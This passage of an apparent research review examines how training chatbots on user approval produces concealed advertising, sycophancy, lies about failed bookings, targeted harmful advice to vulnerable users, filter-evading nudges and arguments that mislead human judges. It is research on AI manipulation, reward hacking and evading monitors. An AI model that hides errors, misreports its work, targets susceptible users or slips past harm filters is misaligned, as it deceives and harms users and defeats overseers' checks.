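The researchers did not estimate how much backlash would reverse this, but their figures allow a rough calculation. For every 100 shoppers, concealment leads to 20.5 fewer sponsored choices and 7.7 fewer people noticing the promotion. It benefits the seller only if each noticed attempt later leads to a loss of more than 20.5 ÷ 7.7, or about 2.7, sponsored choices. Refusals during the conversation don't count towards this loss, because the 61.2% already excludes anyone who noticed the pitch and picked another book. In the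 score formula, wc, the part of the later loss that the metric counts, must therefore exceed about 2.7 for concealment to score higher.

The estimate is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the fall in noticing runs from 0.2 to 15.1 points. Even with the fall in choices held fixed, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1.4 to about 100 sponsored choices.

Concealed persuasion also has to beat neutral descriptions, which fewer people noticed. It would be the seller's best option only if each noticed attempt hurt the seller as much as losing about 2.7 to 3.5 sponsored choices. Above that range, neutral descriptions would do better. If we use detection accuracy instead of the share who reported bias, the range disappears, and the seller would switch directly from blunt persuasion to neutral descriptions at about 2.4 lost choices. The figures are too uncertain to rule out a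 wider range, but they suggest that a seller who counted backlash might have stopped persuading people instead of hiding the persuasion.

### How a real shop might differ

Participants made one choice and never came back, so the seller could not lose later sales when they noticed an attempt to influence them. A real bookshop has regular customers. Suppose one would otherwise choose another 30 sponsored books over the years. A 9% chance of losing that customer after a noticed attempt would be enough to make concealment better for the seller than the blunt pitch. At about 12%, neutral descriptions would be better than either.

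A shop also earns money on books that nobody sponsors. If a sponsor's fee is worth a fifth of the profit on an ordinary sale, 2.7 sponsored choices earn the shop only about half the profit on one ordinary sale, and it could easily lose more than that by annoying a customer. The sponsor, however, wants its own book sold, and much of the backlash falls on whoever runs the chatbot. Sponsors might therefore push for blunt persuasion even when the shop would prefer something subtler.

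The stakes were also low. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so many probably didn't care much which book they got. People choosing a mortgage would have more reason to check a chatbot's claims and to be angry if it misled them, so manipulation could be more likely to be recognized and have worse consequences for the chatbot's operator when it was.

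The 20.5-point figure may also overstate how much subtlety reduces persuasion. The models were following a prompt and had not been trained to persuade without being noticed. The concealment prompt told them to describe all the books at similar length, which made it harder to undersell the alternatives. A different prompt might have allowed that tactic and told the models to avoid superlatives.

Concealment also seemed to reduce sponsored choices more with some models than with others. With Gemini 3 Pro, they fell from 62.5% to 50.6%, while with DeepSeek v3.2 they fell from 64.2% to 28.7%. Only about 80 people used each model in each condition, and the differences between models were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But if Gemini's smaller fall is real, and noticing fell by the average amount, concealment with Gemini would break even if each user who noticed the promotion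 meant a loss of about 1.5 sponsored choices, instead of 2.7.

Training might further reduce how much effectiveness advertisements lose by being subtle. *NaiAD* (2026) describes training a language model on about 10,000 examples of answers that contain advertisements. The model's coherence score rose from 63% to 78% of the maximum, and its advertising effectiveness score rose from 67% to 81%. But people may still notice a coherent advertisement, and training could also make blunt persuasion more effective. The loss shrinks only if training improves subtle advertisements more than blunt ones.

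The persuasion condition ran in January 2026, and the labelled and concealed conditions ran in February as a separate study. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, which could skew the comparison in either direction. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement that it was testing advertisements in ChatGPT to 9 February, the day the second study began. If that news made people more suspicious of chatbots, concealment may reduce noticing by more than 7.7 points.

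### Advertising in chatbots in 2026

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly after that announcement. *Ads in ChatGPT* (Torossian, 2026), a guide for marketers, reports that it was open to advertisers in 63 countries by October. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week and introduces a visual ad format and more ways for advertisers to measure results. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while users wait for a reply, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model chooses ads by interpreting what the user wants over several messages and running an auction among advertisers.

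Ai and colleagues cite OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity as examples of companies that leave the chatbot's answer unchanged and add the advertisement separately. This is closer to the chat placement condition than to a chatbot that subtly plays down competing products. The large effects in the book experiments may not apply to advertising that stays outside the answer.

A newer advertising format comes closer to persuasion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advertisement talk to an AI agent sponsored by the business. According to a Korean news report, 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, the tests involve some US advertisers, and the conversations are clearly labelled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The nearest comparison is labelled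 persuasion, where 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book. But people who click on an advertisement have already shown some interest and know whose agent they are talking to, while the book buyers were using what looked like a general shopping assistant.

How well a chatbot's advertisements blend in could depend on what the company measures. Ai and colleagues had people compare chatbot answers that differed in where an advertisement appeared. Readers liked it least at the start, where it was easy to see. When the advertisement had no label, they preferred it late in the answer but said they would be more likely to click on it if it came after the answer. Tuning on readers' preferences would therefore put an unlabelled advertisement inside the answer, while tuning on clicks would put it afterwards. Labelled advertisements did best after the answer on both measures, so labelling removed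 this incentive to blend them in. The readers were judging examples side by side, and real clicks may differ.

Developers are already training models for related decisions. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a system that learns to write advertisements into answers, using predicted clicks and feedback from a language model that plays the user. The training penalizes it for inserting too many advertisements. Whether such training favors subtlety depends partly on whether the simulated user reacts to a sales pitch as a person would. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide whether an advertisement should appear. Its developers put particular weight on avoiding badly timed advertisements because users can see them, so users' likely annoyance leads the system to show fewer advertisements rather than hide them better.

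Shoppers who suspect a chatbot of steering them can sometimes counter it by adding a request to their message. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged by their operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. It found that the most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. If such requests became common, sellers would lose far more when shoppers spotted a promotion than they did in the book experiments, and would have more reason to avoid raising suspicion.

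## A model trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

The chatbots in the book experiments hid their persuasion because they were prompted to. The prediction is that optimization should produce subtlety without such a prompt. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour emerged, and they tried to filter it out. In one setting, the filter stopped a model from lying, but the model used a subtler tactic instead.

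### The training loop

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. In each round, it held a batch of conversations with users simulated by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. To imitate a thumbs-up button, which people press only now and then, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

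They then updated the model using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO can learn from single replies marked good or bad, the kind of data a thumbs-up button provides, whereas many training methods need two replies to the same message and a judgement of which is better. It makes the model more likely to give replies like the good ones and less likely to give replies like the bad ones. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. For most of their results, the researchers used the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would.

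The results don't seem to depend on KTO. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Four kinds of conversation

| Setting | What the user wants | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Help with a temptation such as drink, gambling or theft | Approval of the temptation |
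| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket | Not mentioning that the booking failed |
| Risky actions | Advice on whether to do something harmful, such as smoking or skipping medication | Replies that feel good, especially after the user has gone ahead and enjoyed it |
| Politics | The chatbot's opinion on a political question | Agreement with the user's ideology |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot had to learn general habits instead of memorizing what to say to each user.

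Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In therapy conversations, the chatbot told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an essential drug probably wouldn't make much difference. In a political conversation, it praised Stalin for crushing his opponents.

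Average ratings rose from 4.3 to 8.6 in therapy talk, from 2.9 to 8.3 in booking, from 8.4 to 9.5 for risky actions and from 6.8 to 9.6 in politics. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which, at 27 billion parameters, was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Most of this behaviour was crude. The therapy and politics models learned sycophancy, and training did not push them to be subtle about it because the simulated users liked being agreed with and never became suspicious. The score formula favours subtlety only when being recognised lowers the score.

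Some tactics also spread to conversations where the model had not been trained. The model trained only on risky actions began falsely claiming to have made bookings when the researchers tested it in the booking setting, where its average rating was 7.7. A company could therefore find a manipulative tactic in a product even if that product's users had never rewarded it.

### Two users in a hundred

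Many people who ask for help with an addiction would prefer honest advice to approval. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The first group gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed a harmful plan, and the second did so when it advised against one. The chatbot could read notes about each user, similar to a real product's memory feature. The notes described the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the second as independent.

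Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating the other 98% properly. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who sends the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

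The average ratings show why targeting wins:

| Training | Rating from users who want approval | Rating from users who want honest advice | Average if 2% want approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Only users who want approval | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2% of users want approval | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A model that encouraged everyone's worst impulses would get terrible ratings from this population, so selection removes it, but a model that does this only with the 2% gets no worse ratings from the rest.

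Targeting hardly affects the overall average, though. The rise from 4.3 to 6.5 among 2% of users adds only 0.04 points, about a ninth of the total improvement. Nearly all the rest comes from better ratings by users who wanted honest advice. A company that watched its average rating would see a model that most people liked slightly more. If the same share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were susceptible, that would be 24 million people.

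This is selection over people, not over tactics: the harmful replies stayed crude, but only susceptible users received them.

The susceptible users were no worse at spotting manipulation. Williams and colleagues point out that, although the notes called them gullible, these users were consistent raters who rewarded approval of what they already wanted to do. In the score formula, the two groups differed in how much they rewarded the tactic (g and h), not in how often they recognized it (r). A real user who knows a chatbot is flattering them and enjoys it could teach a model the same behavior.

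The word "gullible" in the notes might have made the targets too obvious, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, the groups differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullibility notes, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful with them. When the two groups' first messages differed only subtly, the model had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but did better after a second. When the first messages came from the same pool, so that only later replies could distinguish the groups, the model still learned to target susceptible users but often misjudged who they were. In these two harder versions, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

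However, half of the users in these follow-up tests were susceptible, and the 2% result came from a test with notes that described people's gullibility directly. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model could find a very small group from faint clues.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could lead a model to give false information to everyone who uses it.

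### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public benchmarks of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first measures how much a user's guess changes the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or piece of mathematics depends on what the user says about the work. The third counts how often the model completes a sentence in a toxic way. Higher scores are worse on all three.

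| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users want approval | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% want approval | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that harmed 2% of its users scored about the same as the original. Nothing in the test questions suggested that the user was susceptible, so the model answered as it would for the other 98%.

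When a user with no notes about them asked one of the trained models whether to try methamphetamine, it strongly advised against the drug. When the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, it enthusiastically recommended the drug. An evaluator who suspects that a model targets dependent people can test for it by adding such lines. But an evaluator is unlikely to guess that a model treats people differently because they own a red stethoscope cover, which was one of the cues in the colour experiment.

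Researchers have since worked on more specific tests. For example, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users of AI assistants.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, and in some runs these made up 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, but it gave the model better scores than the original model on all three tests. A company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

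### A failed booking

In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to make a reservation with a software tool, which always returns an error. The user can't see the error. The instructions for the simulated user include the line "The user doesn't like errors", so an honest reply earns a low rating.

In training, the model learned three ways to avoid admitting that a booking had failed. It claimed that the booking had gone through, questioned whether the user should book at all, or carried on as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking for more details. One couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary, and the chatbot told them they had one for Friday at 7:30.

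The chatbot's instructions made the opportunity for deception unusually clear by stating that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. But they also prohibited it from giving out ticket details it hadn't obtained from the tool, so the lies violated them.

Users couldn't spot the lie during the conversation, but they would almost certainly discover it after giving their rating, when the couple turned up at the restaurant and found no reservation.

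Asking for a second rating afterwards might not fix this. If every user discovered the lie and changed their rating to 1, the average of the first and second ratings would still be about 4.6, well above the 2.9 that the mostly honest original model received. The second rating would need nearly three-quarters of the weight for the original model to score higher. This rough calculation assumes that users who got an honest reply wouldn't raise their rating later.

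### What happened when a filter removed the lies

Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and flag harmful ones, which they left out of training. Unlike the users, this filter could see the tool's error message. Its instructions also listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

With the filter, the model learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying to them about bookings. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The original model mentioned a technical problem and said it would try again. After training without the filter, the model invented a $50 pass. After training with it, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, so a user who took this advice might never learn that the booking system was down.

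The model had already used nudges of this kind without the filter, so the filter didn't have to create the tactic. It removed the lies, and nudging remained as a way to earn high ratings.

Two features of the setting made nudging easier. Users often expressed doubts in their first message, which the chatbot could reinforce. Some error messages also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. When a user wanted to see *Swan Lake*, for example, the chatbot remarked that its slow pace wasn't for everyone and offered to look for livelier shows. It was partly following instructions, but it still hid the error. The error message in the festival case had no such instruction, only a warning not to give incorrect information.

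Nobody tested whether people notice the nudges less than the lies. Williams and colleagues judged the nudges harder to detect, and the filter often missed them. But the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to measure the results, and it could identify nudging when asked about it specifically. A tactic that is missed in a general check for harm may be fairly easy to find for someone who knows what to look for.

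### Whose recognition caused the shift

The booking result is the clearest case so far of training moving a system from a cruder tactic to a subtler one, though the pressure came from the filter rather than from users.

All four conditions held for the filter, the first two by design. When the filter recognized a lie, the conversation lost all its value as a good example, and this affected training immediately. Nudging still worked well enough to earn good ratings, and the model found it through random variation in its replies.

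Users' ability to spot manipulation did not push the model toward subtler influence here. The simulated users couldn't detect the lie before they rated it, and they never came back to complain. Training on their ratings alone favored the tactic that real users would eventually discover. The score formula allows this when the metric ignores later losses.

The experiment therefore supports a more general version of the prediction: if a system loses reward whenever a detector catches it, training can favor whatever the detector misses. Real users could act as detectors by giving a thumbs-down whenever they felt manipulated. They would be much weaker detectors than this filter, since they can't see what the software did. And in the book experiments, many people who noticed the steering went along with it anyway.

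Carroll (2024), one of the lead researchers, compared the problem to whack-a-mole in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study. If developers remove a behaviour but not the incentive for it, the behaviour may return in a subtler form, and this could happen in many settings besides booking.

### Where filtering helped and where it failed

The researchers tried four filters. The first checked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, the second checked them against a long list of principles, and the third rated their harm from 1 to 5 and excluded anything above 2. For the fourth, the researchers used the first filter's judgements but trained the model against the flagged conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining the stricter 1-to-5 scale with training against flagged conversations brought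 no extra benefit. Carroll described the improvement as modest in therapy talk and small in booking.

Filtering failed in two ways. In the booking and risky-action settings, it let through too many harmful replies because they were mild. One user was torn about selling counterfeit designer goods. The chatbot acknowledged the legal risk, then said that there was no right or wrong answer and that wanting to provide for oneself was something to be proud of, and the user went ahead.

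In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. The model trained only on borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless, but it still learned to produce harmful ones. Even among these borderline conversations, the more approving replies probably got higher ratings, and the model learned to be more approving than any example it had seen. If so, even a filter that caught every harmful conversation might not be enough, because the ratings of harmless ones can also favor approving replies.

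This second failure is also evidence against the prediction, because the crude behaviour came back even though the filter recognized it. Some replies became softer. When a truck driver asked whether smoking might be necessary for his job, for example, the chatbot said it wasn't there to lecture him, then agreed that smoking was a necessary tool. But a clear switch to a different tactic appeared only in booking, where the model had an alternative that could please the user and pass the filter.

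### Whether the model meant to hide anything

A model could learn to nudge through selection alone, or it could deliberately hide the error. To look for signs of intent, Williams and colleagues asked trained models to write their reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying.

In one booking conversation, a user wanted to fly to Bali but worried about monkeys at the temples. The model trained without the filter planned to reply "without mentioning the error", on the grounds that mentioning it would not be helpful. This looks like a decision to withhold information. The model trained with the filter planned to address the worry about monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations. Its plan mentioned neither the error nor any need to avoid detection. The plan fits selection better than a deliberate attempt to fool the filter, though it is only one example.

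The therapy models mostly justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 replies, in one case reasoning that the doctors were wrong. Models rarely wrote that they wanted to exploit someone's weaknesses.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence for or against an intent to manipulate. The explanation may not match what produced the answer, and Williams and colleagues had to use a very forceful prompt to get detailed explanations. The models consistently found reasons for whatever training had rewarded, a pattern the researchers call "motivated reasoning". A reviewer looking for admissions of manipulation would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

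### Longer conversations

Most of the training used conversations of only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, to see whether rewarding longer-term results makes manipulation worse, as some researchers expect. They found no significant increase in harm compared with the short ones.

The researchers don't find this reassuring. Training on long conversations was unstable, so they think their method was too weak to learn long-term strategies. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. This prediction is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

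It also can't show whether counting later losses in training would lead to honesty or to subtler manipulation, because even ten exchanges in one sitting end before the couple reaches the restaurant. To test this, researchers would need simulated users who discover lies, remember them, and stop using the product.

### How realistic the users were

Several parts of the setup are artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took a harmful risk always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not how common it is in real products.

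Their main reply is that only a few real users need to resemble the simulated ones, because the model could find and target them even if they were only 2% of users. They expect such users to exist because some people like having their views confirmed, some rate a response before its bad effects appear, and some can't see what the chatbot has done. A few may also reward harmful responses on purpose.

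This reply works well for the booking lies, since no user can see the tool's error message. It is less convincing for therapy talk. The simulated users there rewarded approval every time, while a real person who wants to quit smoking might welcome encouragement to smoke one evening and resent it the next morning. Less consistent ratings would make the pattern harder to learn. And because the simulated users never became suspicious or angry, the study can't show how a model would adapt to people who do.

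Developers may also train real products on simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, notes a growing body of work on the promise of this approach. One of the advertising systems described earlier already learns partly from a language model that plays the user. In such a product, a simulated user who is too easy to please would directly cause manipulation, even if real users are harder to please.

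*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which real people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with AI models. The experiments measured the models' tendency to use manipulative tactics and the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. But they didn't train the models on people's reactions, so they can't show which tactics that training would reinforce.

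Williams and colleagues considered repeating their training with real users but decided it would be very expensive and possibly unethical, since the model might encourage someone to take drugs. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks with human judges.

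## Training that makes human judges easier to mislead

A person who approves a program with a hidden bug hasn't been pressured or flattered, but training still rewards the system for the missed mistake, just as it would for a manipulative tactic that went unnoticed. A shopper who notices a sales pitch may buy anyway, while a judge who spots an error marks the answer wrong, so paid judges test more strictly whether detection pushes systems toward subtler influence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to test whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch.

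### Judges with a time limit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings, train a "reward model" to predict them, and train the chatbot to get high scores from that model. Wen and colleagues applied this method to two small language models.

One model answered questions about passages several thousand words long. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct judgements. For each task, they saw answers to 250 questions, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training.

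The researchers trained the reading model on either people's judgements of similar arguments or general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
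|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they compare the versions on the same questions. After the first kind of reading training, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

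The judges didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than training itself.

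### Why people missed the errors

Before training, the reading model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently, chose quotations that seemed to support its case, and invented more convincing evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics.

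An invented statistic is a more blatant falsehood than a muddled argument, but harder to catch in three minutes. Training can therefore make errors subtle, in the sense that few people notice them, without making them milder.

The trained model's programs were more tangled and had fewer separate parts, so the judges struggled to follow them and relied on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

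The two easy tests worked much like the filter in the booking experiment. A program that failed them earned nothing, but one that passed could earn the full reward despite deeper faults. The model then fooled people whose tests it had never seen, presumably because their tests were similar to the two easy ones.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method for detecting signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. Their model may not have represented its errors as deception, though the method could also have failed for other reasons.

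### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training may explain much of the result. Carroll, who also helped lead the study of simulated thumbs-up ratings, does not dispute that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people.

Their main objection is that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to be convincing instead.

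Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model, and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

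The original team replied that it had left the passage out deliberately, to simulate people who don't have time to check a long document. It added that nothing in the training explicitly rewarded deceiving those people. Simulating this is reasonable, but a company that wanted accurate answers would normally give its model enough text to find them.

The critique casts more doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such models than on how these models affected people. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model, although they found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems too. The judges did accept more wrong answers, most likely because the training rewarded plausible answers that nobody could check.

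### Judges who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when judges can't see everything a model does. They assume that judges rate what they believe happened, based on what they can see. Training then favors whatever behaviour looks best. If that isn't the behaviour that really is best, it must have at least one of two faults:

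- **Deceptive inflation:** it leads judges to overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would.
- **Overjustification:** it gives up some real value so that judges won't underestimate it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a driver and can then try to install a second piece of software. The user sees only a log. The outcome is worth 11 points to the user if the second installation succeeds, −4 if it visibly fails, and 1 if the assistant stops after the driver. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which adds an adjustable penalty. Suppose the penalty is 5 points, so that a hidden failure is worth −9.

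The log looks the same whether the assistant hid a failure or stopped after the driver. If the user thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure, they value it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. That is better than the −4 they would give a visible failure. If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are as follows:

| Behaviour | True value | Rating with 20% suspicion | Rating with 60% suspicion |
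|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |

With 20% suspicion, the best-rated assistant hides its failures, even though the user would be better off with one that showed them. If a hidden failure looked exactly like a success, the hiding assistant would score even higher, averaging 11.

With these numbers, hiding a failure stops being the better strategy for the assistant once the user's suspicion passes 50%. Marking down every suspiciously quiet log is enough, even if the user never catches a hidden error. Wariness leads to honesty in this example partly because the assistant has only one way to hide a failure. If it could also write a fake success message, it might do that instead.

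Suspicion can also penalize an honest assistant. If only one attempt in five succeeded, trying would be worth −1 on average, so stopping after the driver would be best. But a user with 60% suspicion would rate stopping at −5, because it looks like a hidden failure. Training would then produce an assistant that tries anyway and openly shows the result.

A shopping experiment found a similar incentive in real language models. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small models that advised shoppers who could see a product's price but not its features. When one model had information that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training for shoppers' immediate satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's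 internal estimates suggested that it still represented the truth almost as well as before but had mostly stopped reporting it.

The same group also tried letting the judge learn the outcome before giving a rating. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played the shopper, bought something, and learned from a simulation whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. Training on immediate ratings had raised satisfaction but lowered the usefulness of the advice to below zero, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Training on the delayed ratings raised both satisfaction and usefulness. When asked for a television with 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the options had it, while the model trained on delayed ratings said that none did.

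This is some evidence about what would happen if the couple reached the restaurant before rating the chatbot, which the booking experiment left open. Counting the later loss made the model more honest in this case. But the simulation directly revealed whether a product met the shopper's needs, so an honest answer could score higher than a lie.

### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. An audience of 20 simulated people compared two messages at a time, and the researchers trained each model on the one the majority preferred. In the version of this training discussed below, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

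| Contest and model | Gain in win rate | Type of deception | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
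| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The gain is over a tie with the original model, so 5.9 points means winning 55.9% of comparisons.

Deception rose in five of the six cases, though most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product about 14% more often, or roughly three more pitches in every thousand. The paper's summary pairs this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from a different training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive, so winning an audience doesn't always require more deception.

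El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't.

The audience saw only the competing messages and couldn't check them against the product description or news story. In one case, the original model's message didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the trained model's message described it as "soft and flexible silicone", a detail missing from the product description. A simulated buyer couldn't discover that the detail was invented, return the case or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and "penalize fabricated information", which might reduce the problem. The prediction depends on that penalty, which the experiment leaves out.

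In the study's check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But they too only compared descriptions, without buying or using the products.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which also studied real audiences, found that the factors that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, although their claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy. People don't seem to reliably penalize false claims within a conversation, perhaps because they rarely check them.

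### What happens when bold lies cost nothing

The three main studies differ in how easily a judge could catch the model and what that would cost it:

| Study | What the judge could see | Cost of being caught | Was subtlety measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | People saw the passage or program for a few minutes, but the reward model for reading saw no passage | Lower reward for failing an easy test or sounding implausible | Yes, by how many wrong answers people accepted |
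| Lang and colleagues | Only the log | A low rating for visible failures, and for quiet logs if the user is suspicious | No, the model assumes that hidden errors leave no trace |
| El and Zou | Only the competing messages | At most a lost comparison, with no way to check facts | No, only how often messages were deceptive |

Only Wen and colleagues measured whether errors became harder to spot, and found that they did. In their programming task, the model also earned no reward when its errors were easy to find. If that penalty pushes models towards subtlety, crude falsehoods should become more common without it.

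A newer experiment supports this. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor moved a simulated juror towards conviction, with no separate penalty for inventing evidence. When the juror started 10% convinced, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

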